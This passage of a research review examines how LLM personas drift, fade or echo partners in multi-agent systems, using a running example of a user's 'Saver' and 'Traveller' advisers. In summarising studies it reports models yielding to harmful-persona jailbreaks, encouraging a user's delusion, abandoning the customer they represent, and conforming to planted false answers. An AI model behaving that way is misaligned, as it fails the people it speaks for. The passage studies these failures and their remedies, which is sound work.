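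Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move. Whenever the projection fell below a threshold $\tau$, they added back just enough of the axis to restore it, with $v$ scaled to length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\right)$$

They set $\tau$ near the default's usual position and applied the rule in a band of layers in Qwen and Llama. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona to get round a model's safety training, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, the original Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With the rule applied, Qwen hedged and pointed the user towards healthier behaviour.

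None of the four tests measured role-playing, so how much the limit would weaken a harmless character is unknown. Under the limit, Qwen still accepted the part of the information broker, but it refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. A Saver under the same limit might keep its name but start giving balanced advice. The study also used simulated users and fairly small models without reasoning training. In addition, a single straight line can capture only part of a character.

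Moving a model away from its default character is risky because it makes harmful characters possible, but many of the other characters are harmless. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### A persona that is represented but not enacted

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent that already had a conversation behind it, unlike the debugger that called itself Qwen, which had only just received its role. Paul was a personal assistant that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automatic "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check for things to do. When its user greeted it on the messaging service Discord, the agent replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul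 as somebody else.

The failure came from a fault in the surrounding software, which supplied Paul's persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history remained. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had gradually weakened the persona. But the failure did not occur in any of the 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

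This fault made an experiment possible. Fraile Navarro counted three kinds of failure: treating Paul as someone else, not recognising the channel, and answering the human with the code word meant for heartbeats. None of the 20 sessions with the persona prompt on every turn failed. When the prompt appeared only on the first turn and was followed by between one and 15 heartbeats, 37 of 40 sessions failed. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and further heartbeats did not make failure more likely. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in ten out of ten sessions.

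Some agents seemed to recover without the prompt. When the user contradicted the agent, as had happened in the original incident, 13 of 37 failed sessions returned to ordinary conversation. Across two rounds of the experiment, Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that still had the prompt did.

These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after the people and models rating the answers disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. Even the agents with the prompt mentioned the underlying model, in answers such as "Paul, Opus 4.5 under the hood", but they differed from the agents without it in which identity they called "I".

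Fraile Navarro calls a persona "represented" when information about it is available to the model, and "enacted" when the agent speaks as it. The recovered agents could read everything Paul had said, and they talked to the user normally, but they no longer spoke as Paul. In another experiment, where the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, none of the ten agents without the prompt showed any sign of confusion. Someone reading the conversation would have noticed nothing until the agents were asked who they were, when all ten identified themselves as Claude.

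This failure affects whom an agent speaks for, and a judge that scores only tone and facts could easily miss it. Ana's Saver is safe from this failure as long as the orchestrator sends the Saver's prompt on every call. The developer could also occasionally ask each agent whose side it is on, in a separate call that leaves the transcript unchanged.

When Paul's persona disappeared, about 27,000 characters of system prompt remained from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Those instructions may have helped turn Paul into Claude, so the results don't establish that the trained default took over by itself. A test with an empty system prompt could have separated the influence of the instructions from that of training.

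Losing the prompt also did not always make an agent treat Paul as someone else. After a conversation with a person that was rich in details about Paul, none of the 20 agents without the prompt did so. Some of them may have changed without saying so, however, because Fraile Navarro introduced the direct question about identity only in later experiments. All of these results come from one model and one software set-up.

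### What the model makers want to stay fixed

Companies that make models want something to remain constant beneath an assigned persona. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on how its general-access models should behave. The constitution permits personas with other identities, but they may not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona", in the wording quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic also notes that people can imagine other characters without losing themselves, and hopes that its models will keep returning to their identity as Claude.

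OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026 and organised around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what both allow, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The firm safety boundaries must hold, and the model must be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.

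The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is much freer about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that it drops most of the detailed style rules and leaves more to users' preferences. The rest has changed less, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

Under either set of rules, a developer can probably make the Saver dry, stubborn and opposed to the boat. The limits concern honesty and safety, but also restrict whom a character can speak for. InnerPond told its agents to speak as part of the user's inner dialogue. Under Anthropic's current rule, such an agent would have to admit to being an AI if the user sincerely asked, so it could never be entirely the user's own voice.

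Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. The documents are good evidence of what the companies are training for, but weaker evidence of how a model will behave during a long role-play.

### Different parts from the same player

One reply is that characters don't need separate authors. A novelist with one set of opinions can write a convincing quarrel, and in Dialogical Self Theory a single person speaks from many I-positions. Ana herself speaks for both her wish to save and her wish to travel. She needs the agents to raise different considerations and react differently to what she tells them, and one model may well be able to do this.

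There is decent evidence that one model can play distinct characters. The angel and the demon behaved differently even though they came from the same weights and were equally far from the default. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among roles, so characters pulled along the Assistant Axis can still differ in plenty of other ways. Yang and colleagues used rules to make simulated clients more or less receptive to counselling, and experts could tell the difference.

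Supporters of the third position can accept all this and still point to whatever the prompts leave out. If neither prompt mentions how quickly narrowboats lose value, both agents will rely on the same knowledge and are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the Saver accepts that the boat will keep its value, and then the Traveller accepts it too. Write $A_S$ and $A_T$ for the two acceptances. The second should raise Ana's odds that the claim is true by the factor

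$$\frac{P(A_T \mid A_S, \text{true})}{P(A_T \mid A_S, \text{false})}$$

If the Traveller had its own sources of information and judged claims as well as the Saver judged arguments in the earlier example, the factor would again be 8. But if the Traveller repeated the Saver's mistakes nine times in ten, the factor could be at most about 1.1, and Ana would learn almost nothing from the Traveller's agreement.

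A shared speaker is therefore a bigger problem when the voices agree on a fact than when one of them raises an objection. If the Saver asks where Ana would live if she fell ill, the question is useful whichever model wrote it, because she can think about the answer herself. But she should look up the boat's resale price even if both voices give the same figure, since the same model produced both.

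A developer could run each agent on a different model to make the voices more independent. That should help with gaps in knowledge that the models don't share, but it may not remove a common default. Three different companies trained Gemma, Qwen and Llama, yet the roles lined up along the main direction in almost the same order in all three, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. Assistants from different companies may therefore resemble one another more than the Saver is meant to resemble the Traveller, though this doesn't mean that they hold the same opinions about boats.

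## Whether a character lasts through a long conversation, and what keeps it there

The three positions differ in what they assume will happen to Ana's Saver if nobody intervenes. Designers who want a fixed character need its persona prompt to keep working after an hour of conversation. Designers who want the character to change have to separate the changes Ana caused from those that would have happened anyway. If one speaker produces every voice, the Saver should drift back towards the default assistant. In most experiments so far, characters fade, sometimes within a few exchanges, but how much they fade depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

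### How researchers measure drift

One way to test whether a character lasts is to give the agent a questionnaire about itself at several points in the conversation. Another is to have outside judges, usually other language models, rate its character from its lines, as Bhandari and colleagues did with personality traits. A third is to ask the agent the same few questions at the start and later, and compare the answers.

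Luo and Laban used the third method, with questions about their advice-seekers' concerns, emotions and motivations. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $A^{(0)}$ is the answer before the conversation, $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ the conversion, then

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

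The result is 0 if the two answers point in the same direction, and it rises as they diverge. Relabelling the transcript for each agent reduced drift by this measure, and it also reduced echoing. The reductions in drift were modest, ranging from 0.006 to 0.042. The largest, for GPT-4o-mini on questions about emotion, was about three quarters of a standard deviation, while DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable improvement.

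This measure counts every change as drift. Suppose the Saver's main worry is at first that Ana has no reserve. Once she shows it that she has enough in the bank to cover two years' costs, it should name a different worry, but the formula would count that as a loss of character.

Measuring can also interfere, because asking the Saver about its worries reminds it of them. Researchers can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the transcript and then discarding the copy, so that the question never enters the real conversation.

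### Describing a character without playing it

The methods can give opposite results for the same agent. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The prompts set the symptoms at high, moderate or low intensity. Each student talked to a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the student filled in an ADHD questionnaire in a copy of the conversation that was then discarded. Three of the five models also acted as observers and rated the last three turns on a matching form. Both forms were scored from 0 to 36.

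In free conversation, the high-intensity students' descriptions of themselves changed by only 0.1 points between the first and last check, but observers' ratings of them fell by 4.0 points. Testing these agents only by self-report questionnaire would have missed that decline.

A model playing an inattentive student can easily stay in character on a questionnaire, because each item is about attention or restlessness and the model only has to answer in line with its prompt. In free conversation, a friend's message might be about a history project, and the model has to work out how an inattentive student would talk about that. It can fail to do so even while the description of the character is still in its prompt.

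Agents' self-descriptions can differ from their behaviour even when they have no particular character to play. Agents told only "You are a student" rated themselves 18.2 on average, almost the same as the students with moderate symptoms, but observers rated their accounts of a school day at 4.4.

The ratings may have fallen even though the character stayed the same, a possibility that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues take seriously. Someone who has already described losing their homework may move on to other subjects, and an observer can rate only what comes up. *Stable Personas* (2026), which reports the same split between self-descriptions and observers' ratings, adds that a neutral conversation partner may give the character little reason to show its traits.

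In a second version of the conversation, the students answered nine fixed prompts about lectures, group work and homework, with follow-ups such as "What do you mean by that?", instead of chatting with a free-ranging friend. The observers' ratings then fell by only 0.1 points, a decline 97% smaller than before. So the models could still play the character when the conversation called for it. But a script that keeps raising concentration will keep producing remarks about it, and it makes the conversation less natural.

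The opposite mismatch can also occur. After the software dropped Paul's system prompt, some of Fraile Navarro's agents chatted normally but said they were Claude. So a developer needs to check both what the Saver says about itself and how it talks to Ana.

### Attention to the system prompt

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how chatbots drift from their instructions and gave the best-known explanation for it. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction. To test the instruction "Always reply in French", they replaced the partner's message with a question about what a tourist does in London, and a short program estimated whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight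 rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models attended less and less to the system prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Before producing each new token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

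If a model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be its length divided by the length of everything so far. A 200-token description of the Saver would get 20% of the attention when the total was 1,000 tokens, and 2% when it reached 10,000.

Real attention isn't even, because the model calculates each weight from how well the earlier token matches what it is processing now. Suppose each token of the Saver's description matched well enough to get $w$ times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of $n$ tokens, the prompt's share would be

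$$\pi = \frac{200w}{200w + (n - 200)}$$

With $w = 10$, the share is 71% at 1,000 tokens and still 17% at 10,000. The prompt's share falls as the text gets longer in both cases, but high relevance can offset much of the effect of length. Each layer of a model also has many separate attention mechanisms, called heads, and a few that attend closely to the prompt might be enough to maintain a character.

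Li and colleagues plotted the share of attention that one head of a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the prompt. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen steadily with every token, whoever wrote it. Using a simplified mathematical model, they explain that a model's own words stay close to the material they came from, while a partner's words bring in something new. If this is right, the Saver should drift faster in a three-way conversation than alone with Ana, because the Traveller adds more text from outside the Saver between the Saver's lines.

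They also tried to reverse the decline. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 2% becomes 14%. This made the chatbots follow their instructions better, but their scores on a test of general knowledge fell as the adjustment grew stronger. Repeating the system prompt lowered the scores by a similar amount and worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation.

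This evidence doesn't establish that dilution causes drift. The two occurred together, and putting extra weight on a prompt would probably make a model follow it more closely, whatever had caused the drift. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which developers who rent a commercial model don't have.

### What the conversation is about

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that two conversations of equal length can weaken a character by different amounts, so dilution isn't the whole explanation. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

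The characters' knowledge, style and avoidance of out-of-character remarks declined in both kinds of conversation, but more in task conversations, even after the researchers controlled for token count. As the characters faded, their answers became more like those of the same model without a persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. Larger models drifted less, but all the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, drifted somewhat.

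This is good evidence for the third position, since the characters moved towards the default assistant rather than in random directions. It also fits what Lu and colleagues saw in models without a persona, which stayed near the default during practical work and moved away from it in emotional conversations. Ana's questions about mooring fees may therefore weaken the Saver's character more than her stories about the year she couldn't pay the rent.

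The decline may not go on for ever. In the rewriting and customer-service tasks of *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. But a customer's requests keep bringing the goal back into the conversation, while Ana might talk for half an hour without mentioning anything that calls for the Saver's caution.

### Very long sessions, summaries and a short anchor

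Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer conversations, using 57 real sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents. Some sessions had thousands of steps. At various points, they copied the transcript and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python and explain why after hours of debugging.

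The researchers measured the default assistant's cautious, impersonal manner; no developer had assigned these models a persona. A judge scored that manner from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared each answer with one the same model gave after meaningless filler of the same length.

In the main comparison, 23 models continued from one session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 lower after the real transcript than after the filler. For the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Among the models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

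The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 in Claude Sonnet 5. But judges from different model families disagreed even about the gap's direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Ding and colleagues trust the pattern across models and the measures that don't use a judge more. For example, after the real transcript, some models ignored an instruction to output only one command, or wrote far more than they did after the filler.

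The gap was already there at the first measurement in each session, and it shrank slightly afterwards. This is only weak evidence against gradual dilution, because the filler was as long as the real transcript, so any effect of length alone would lower both scores and cancel out. The gap therefore reflects an effect of content that sets in early.

These models also drifted away from the default assistant, whereas the characters Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied drifted towards it, so the default is less stable than the third position implies. Some of the drift away from it may be imitation, because most of the models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written.

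Replacing the older part of a long transcript with a summary, as coding agents routinely do, did not restore the original manner. Over 169 summaries, the average gap changed by −0.03, too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set beforehand.

An exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted before the question, did much more. This anchor reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to give a one-line command. Scores returned almost to the maximum in nearly every model. But the reminder "You don't have aesthetic preferences" practically answers a question about favourite languages. On other formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure and no mention of identity worked just as well, so the anchor may work mostly by interrupting the session. A matching anchor for the Saver would tell it that it thinks Ana should keep the flat,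 and it would then repeat this whether or not she had answered its objections.

### Repeating, reminding and correcting

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison of remedies. It shares some authors with the ADHD study. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations between a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms and an attentive friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 for each speaker. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B took turns playing the student. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

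The researchers did not intervene in 200 of the conversations. In the others, they gave the student a message that the friend couldn't see, and removed it after one reply. The message either repeated the whole persona, reminded the student of it in two sentences, or named the behaviour that had drifted. A separate model wrote the last kind by comparing the student's current ratings with those from the first four turns. It then gave a short instruction that suited the moment, perhaps to let some restlessness show while talking about group work.

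They also varied the timing. Some students received the message three times on a fixed schedule, and others whenever their rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from where it started.

| Message to the student | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole persona repeated | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
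| Whole persona repeated | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Drifted behaviour named | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Including the persona in the system prompt on every call was enough to keep Paul calling himself Paul, but it didn't keep the students in the first row behaving in character, even on models from 2026.

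The percentages describe the decline after the eighth turn, when the messages could begin to work. Ratings had already dropped steeply in every group by then, so even the students with the best remedy lost almost eight points overall, including about six points before any correction arrived.

Sending the persona or the reminder only after drift gave no clear advantage over sending it on a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five messages per student instead of three. A developer who repeats the persona can therefore use a simple timer. Repeating the whole persona worked better overall than the short reminder, although the difference was no longer statistically reliable when Leins and colleagues analysed the high and moderate students separately.

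The effect of each message also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings hardly changed over an interval with a message and fell by about five points over one without. The intervals without a message include the steep early drop, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but it still suggests that a message lasting one reply is too brief. Leins and colleagues tried five messages instead of three and saw slightly less decline.

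The 87% needs more caution than the other figures. The correcting model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges then rated, so it may have led the simulated students to mention those symptoms without making them more convincing. A real student doesn't fidget, interrupt and lose track in every stretch of four messages, and nobody rated whether the conversations sounded natural. The remedy also combined several changes, including a second model, fresh ratings and attention to the current topic, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Leins and colleagues themselves warn that stability doesn't establish validity.

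Even so, the ranking makes sense if these characters fade because the model fails to apply its description to the topic at hand. When the description is only repeated, the model still has to work out how it applies, and a specific instruction removes that step. For Ana's Saver, "remember that you are cautious" would probably help less than "you have started giving balanced lists; answer her question about insurance in one dry sentence".

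### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their simulated people to stay in role and regenerated replies when an agent forgot its role, but the characters still drifted. They then changed the model by rewarding it during training for lines that fitted its persona, and they report over 55% less inconsistency.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model held whole conversations and received a score for each line, worked better than training it to imitate examples. The improvement lasted as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns. But Abdulhai and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and most developers can't retrain the much larger commercial models that run systems like InnerPond.

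The model that judges consistency is another weak point. Human raters agreed with one another less often than the model agreed with them. They were rating conversations in which a patient might be recovering or drifting out of character, and a short extract often doesn't show which.

### Whether a remedy also blocks wanted changes

These researchers all counted movement away from the original character as a fault, which is reasonable when nothing in the conversation gives the character a reason to change. But Ana gives the Saver reasons to change. If she has answered its objection about money, a remedy that brings the objection back makes the character worse.

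Relabelling the transcript carries the least risk because it makes clear who said what without suggesting what the Saver should think. Fixed questions are also fairly safe. If an orchestrator occasionally asks the Saver what could go wrong, the Saver can raise concerns without being told what they should be, though it may invent an objection just because the orchestrator asked for one.

Repeating the whole persona is riskier. If the description says that Ana has no reserve, each repetition places that claim closer to the model's next line than her evidence to the contrary. A two-sentence reminder refers the model to the same outdated description, and split-softmax gives that description more weight. The developer can reduce the risk in all three cases by dividing the persona into a core and a state, and updating the state when Ana answers an objection. The repeated text would then say that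 the Saver is dry and careful, remembers the bad year, and no longer worries about the reserve.

Naming the drifted behaviour could be the best remedy or the worst, depending on what behaviour the correction tries to restore. Leins and colleagues tried to restore the student's behaviour from the first four turns, so their correcting model would have treated a justified change as an error and tried to reverse it. The same method could correct only the Saver's manner and loyalty, and leave its stance free to change.

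Training is the hardest method to adjust afterwards, because a developer can't switch off a trained habit for one conversation. A better training reward would score each line against the character's updated state.

These are predictions based on how the remedies work, because no experiment on them counted a justified change as a success. To check them, a researcher could add the remedies to the earlier test that separates persuasion from giving way. The researcher would run many 28-turn conversations for each remedy. At turn 8, a third of the Savers would hear the good reason, a third the empty one and a third something irrelevant. The remedy would begin at turn 12. The researcher would ask each Saver for its view once before the remedy begins and once at the end, each time in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded.

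The table shows invented results, as the share of Savers that no longer oppose the sale at the end.

| Remedy | After a good reason | After an empty reason | After an irrelevant message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| A | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 8% | 5% |

An ordinary drift test uses only the last column, where A and B look equally good. The other columns show that A keeps the Saver from giving way for no reason but leaves it open to persuasion, while B makes the Saver almost impossible to persuade. Comparing the two interviews would also show whether B reversed concessions the Saver had already made.

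With 400 conversations in each cell, the margin of error on a difference between two shares would be about seven percentage points. Testing five remedies and an untreated group would take 7,200 conversations, six times as many as Leins and colleagues ran. Judges should not know which remedy or message a Saver received. They should rate its facts, manner and loyalty separately from its stance, using questions that had not been given to the correcting model.

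## What characters do to one another when they talk

In most of the experiments on drift, a character talked to a friend, an interviewer or a user. Ana's Saver also has to talk to the Traveller, which is a harder test. If the Saver starts praising life on the water, Ana will probably object, because she knows what the Saver is for. The Traveller's instructions cover only its own part, so it is likely to reply as if nothing were wrong. Both the slip and the reply then stay in the transcript that the model uses to write the Saver's next line. Luo and Laban suggest that this kind of feedback loop is one cause of echoing.

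Agents seem poor at correcting one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 456 records of failed communication by type. Agents let weak reasoning pass or made poor use of strong evidence in 156 of them, and dogmatically held incompatible positions in only five.

### A customer who talks like the hotel

The largest study of echoing, *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), comes from the software company Salesforce. It had customer agents buy hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies from seller agents. Each agent had private instructions and a private score to maximise, and saw only the other's messages. The study paired 22 customer set-ups with each of three sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether either agent had taken on the other's role.

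In one conversation, the hotel agent offered to add late checkout to a room for $20, bringing the price to $160 a night. The customer replied as if it were the agent, saying "I've saved that offer for you", describing what "you'll be getting", and asking whether it could help with anything else. The hotel agent didn't remark on this and confirmed the booking.

The published customer prompt sets a budget of $150, adds a point for each dollar below it, subtracts a point for each dollar above it, and values late checkout at three points. By that scoring, the customer lost 20 points by paying the extra $20 and gained only three for late checkout, though a test of task success would count the conversation as a good one.

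Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of runs in which the agents completed a deal, so every case they found would have been scored as a success if the only measure were whether the agents reached a deal.

It is less clear that echoing made the deals worse. One customer began to speak as the hotel only after agreeing a good price. Another, buying a car, said as a salesman would that it could include a $500 camera and lower the price from $35,500 to $35,000, and the dealer accepted. The customer given as an example of staying in role paid $175 for its room. The safer conclusion is that an echoing agent has stopped representing the person it works for, whatever price it gets.

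Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of deal. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply deals. Models that reasoned before answering still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Echoing began after 7.6 turns on average. The true rates may be higher, because GPT-4o, which judged the conversations, was the most lenient of four judges the researchers compared. On the same sample, it flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 flagged it in 46%.

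Telling customer agents that they represented only the customer's interests did not stop echoing in the models that echoed most. A structured reply worked better: each agent had to state its role in a separate field before writing its message, and the program passed on only the message. This cut echoing to 9%, but the researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the overall averages because those include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates.

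Luo and Laban had more success with relabelled transcripts. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on which models played the two parts. They found none in any of the nine pairings when each agent's own lines were marked as "self". But Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave each agent its own version of the history, and many of their agents still echoed, so correct labels probably don't protect every model. Both teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may echo more or less often.

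It is also unclear from these results whether the agents were copying their partners. Customers echoed more than sellers did, but a customer who asks "Is there anything else I can assist you with?" sounds like both the hotel and the default assistant. Luo and Laban's advice-seeker, who turned into an adviser, may likewise have been copying its partner or reverting to the assistant. A better test for Ana's purposes would pair two characters who are both unlike the assistant. If the Saver then began to plead for the boat, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

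### Changing an opinion and changing an identity

An agent can also keep its role but give up its opinion. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) measured both kinds of change. It used GPT-3.5, so the rates it reports are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

Researchers gave each agent a nationality and privately asked it survey questions about international relations, such as whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union. They kept the agents whose answers fitted their country's real survey results and put them in groups of five. They told some groups to collaborate and others to debate and defend their views. After the discussion, they privately asked each agent the same question again. The table shows how many agents changed their private answer.

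| Private opinions before the discussion | Whose answers | Changed after collaboration | Changed after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | Everyone's | 13% | 15% |
| Four against one | The one | 51% | 46% |
| Four against one | The four | 28% | 31% |
| Three against two | The two | 42% | 44% |
| Three against two | The three | 38% | 31% |
| All five differ | Everyone's | 72% | 74% |

Up to 15% of agents in unanimous groups changed their answers, even though no other agent disagreed with them. So some of the change in the other groups is probably instability rather than influence. Majority pressure can't explain all of the change either, because agents changed their answers most often when all five disagreed and there was no majority to join. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people resisted the majority much better when one other person took their side. For these agents,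 having an ally made little difference in debates, though it helped somewhat more in collaboration.

Changes of identity were much rarer. In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent began a turn "As the French agent". Baltaji and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind and found them in about 0.5% of messages during collaboration. They give two different figures for debates, 0.018% and 0.05%, both at least ten times lower. The search would have missed a Spanish agent that argued France's case without calling itself French.

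Baltaji and colleagues state in their abstract that encouraging debate made agents less consistent. The table barely supports this, since debate raised some rates and lowered others, and the counts of identity claims suggest the opposite. An instruction to stand firm might therefore keep the Saver calling itself the Saver without making its opinion any steadier.

### What agents tell the group and what they answer alone

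Many of the GPT-3.5 agents went along with the group during the discussion and returned to their original opinion in private. Some changed their stated view even when they spoke first, apparently because the prompt told them who else was taking part.

Agents can also change their answers privately without saying so in the discussion. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with three of them instructed to keep asserting a false answer. In the turns after they had heard it, the other seven gave the false answer privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the discussion 19.7% of the time. In groups without planted agents, 0.6% of agents ended up with the false answer. A transcript can therefore overstate or understate how much an agent's answer has changed, so a developer should also ask the agent privately.

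Even a private answer may not show whether an agent has changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activations after they have given in to a unanimous group. All four models tested still represented the premise behind their original answer. That doesn't mean they still believed it, since a model can represent an idea without acting on it, as Paul's lost persona showed. In the same study, hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%. An orchestrator that shortens the Saver's history should therefore keep the lines in which the Saver states its view.

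Newer models can seem to agree or disagree strongly while rarely changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, drew questions from the same survey collection as Baltaji and colleagues, but tested GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 and Inkling and gave them no personas. Before each turn, an agent received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Agents reported strong agreement with their partner in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet they ended with the answer they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

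This may be because they disagreed little to begin with. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with most messages. A developer should still be wary of judging Ana's voices by how heated their exchange sounds. If the Saver's prompt tells it to be combative, its objections may reflect that prompt more than any problem with the plan.

### How many others agree

A system with ten inner voices, like InnerPond, could surround one voice with several that disagree with it. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how models respond to such a group. Six scripted agents answered a reasoning question before the model did. The researchers counted how often the model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

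When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest model from each of five families abandoned 10% to 40% of its correct answers. When the six had been right for several rounds before giving a wrong answer, each model abandoned 15% to 44%.

In the best-known test of majority size, six agents gave wrong answers for several rounds and then the right one. Llama3-70B wrongly answered 69.9% of the questions it could answer alone, but only 32.6% when three agents behaved this way instead of six. Weng and colleagues call this conformity, but it is closer to distrust, because the model was rejecting a correct answer from a group that had been unreliable. A smaller majority didn't always reduce errors. When one of the six agents dissented, Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 40%.

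Group size may matter less when the prompt already asks for agreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the dissenters' prompt gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in", and 55% to 65% of agents conformed in groups of ten to forty, with no trend by size. A similar phrase in an orchestrator's prompt, such as a request to support the other voices, could produce agreement that Ana would mistake for a result of the discussion.

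Weng and colleagues also tried two remedies, one of which replaced the usual "helpful assistant" prompt with one that described an independent thinker. They measured independence as the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone and still answered correctly both after a history with reliable partners and after one with unreliable partners. The new prompt raised independence by about 11 percentage points in both models tested, to 40.0% for Llama3-70B and 68.6% for Qwen2-72B.

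Asking the model to double-check its answer had mixed results. Llama3-70B's independence rose to 68.5%. But when previously reliable partners gave a wrong answer, double-checking raised Qwen2-72B's error rate from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model switched to the majority's answer on the second look. An orchestrator that asks the Saver "Are you sure?" might likewise give it another chance to yield.

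### Picking up a partner's way of writing

Two characters can become harder to tell apart even if neither changes its opinion. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 two opposite personalities. The "creative" agents were extroverted, agreeable and open to experience, while the "analytical" agents were introverted, antagonistic and closed to experience. Each agent wrote a personal story, either alone or after reading one by an agent of the other type.

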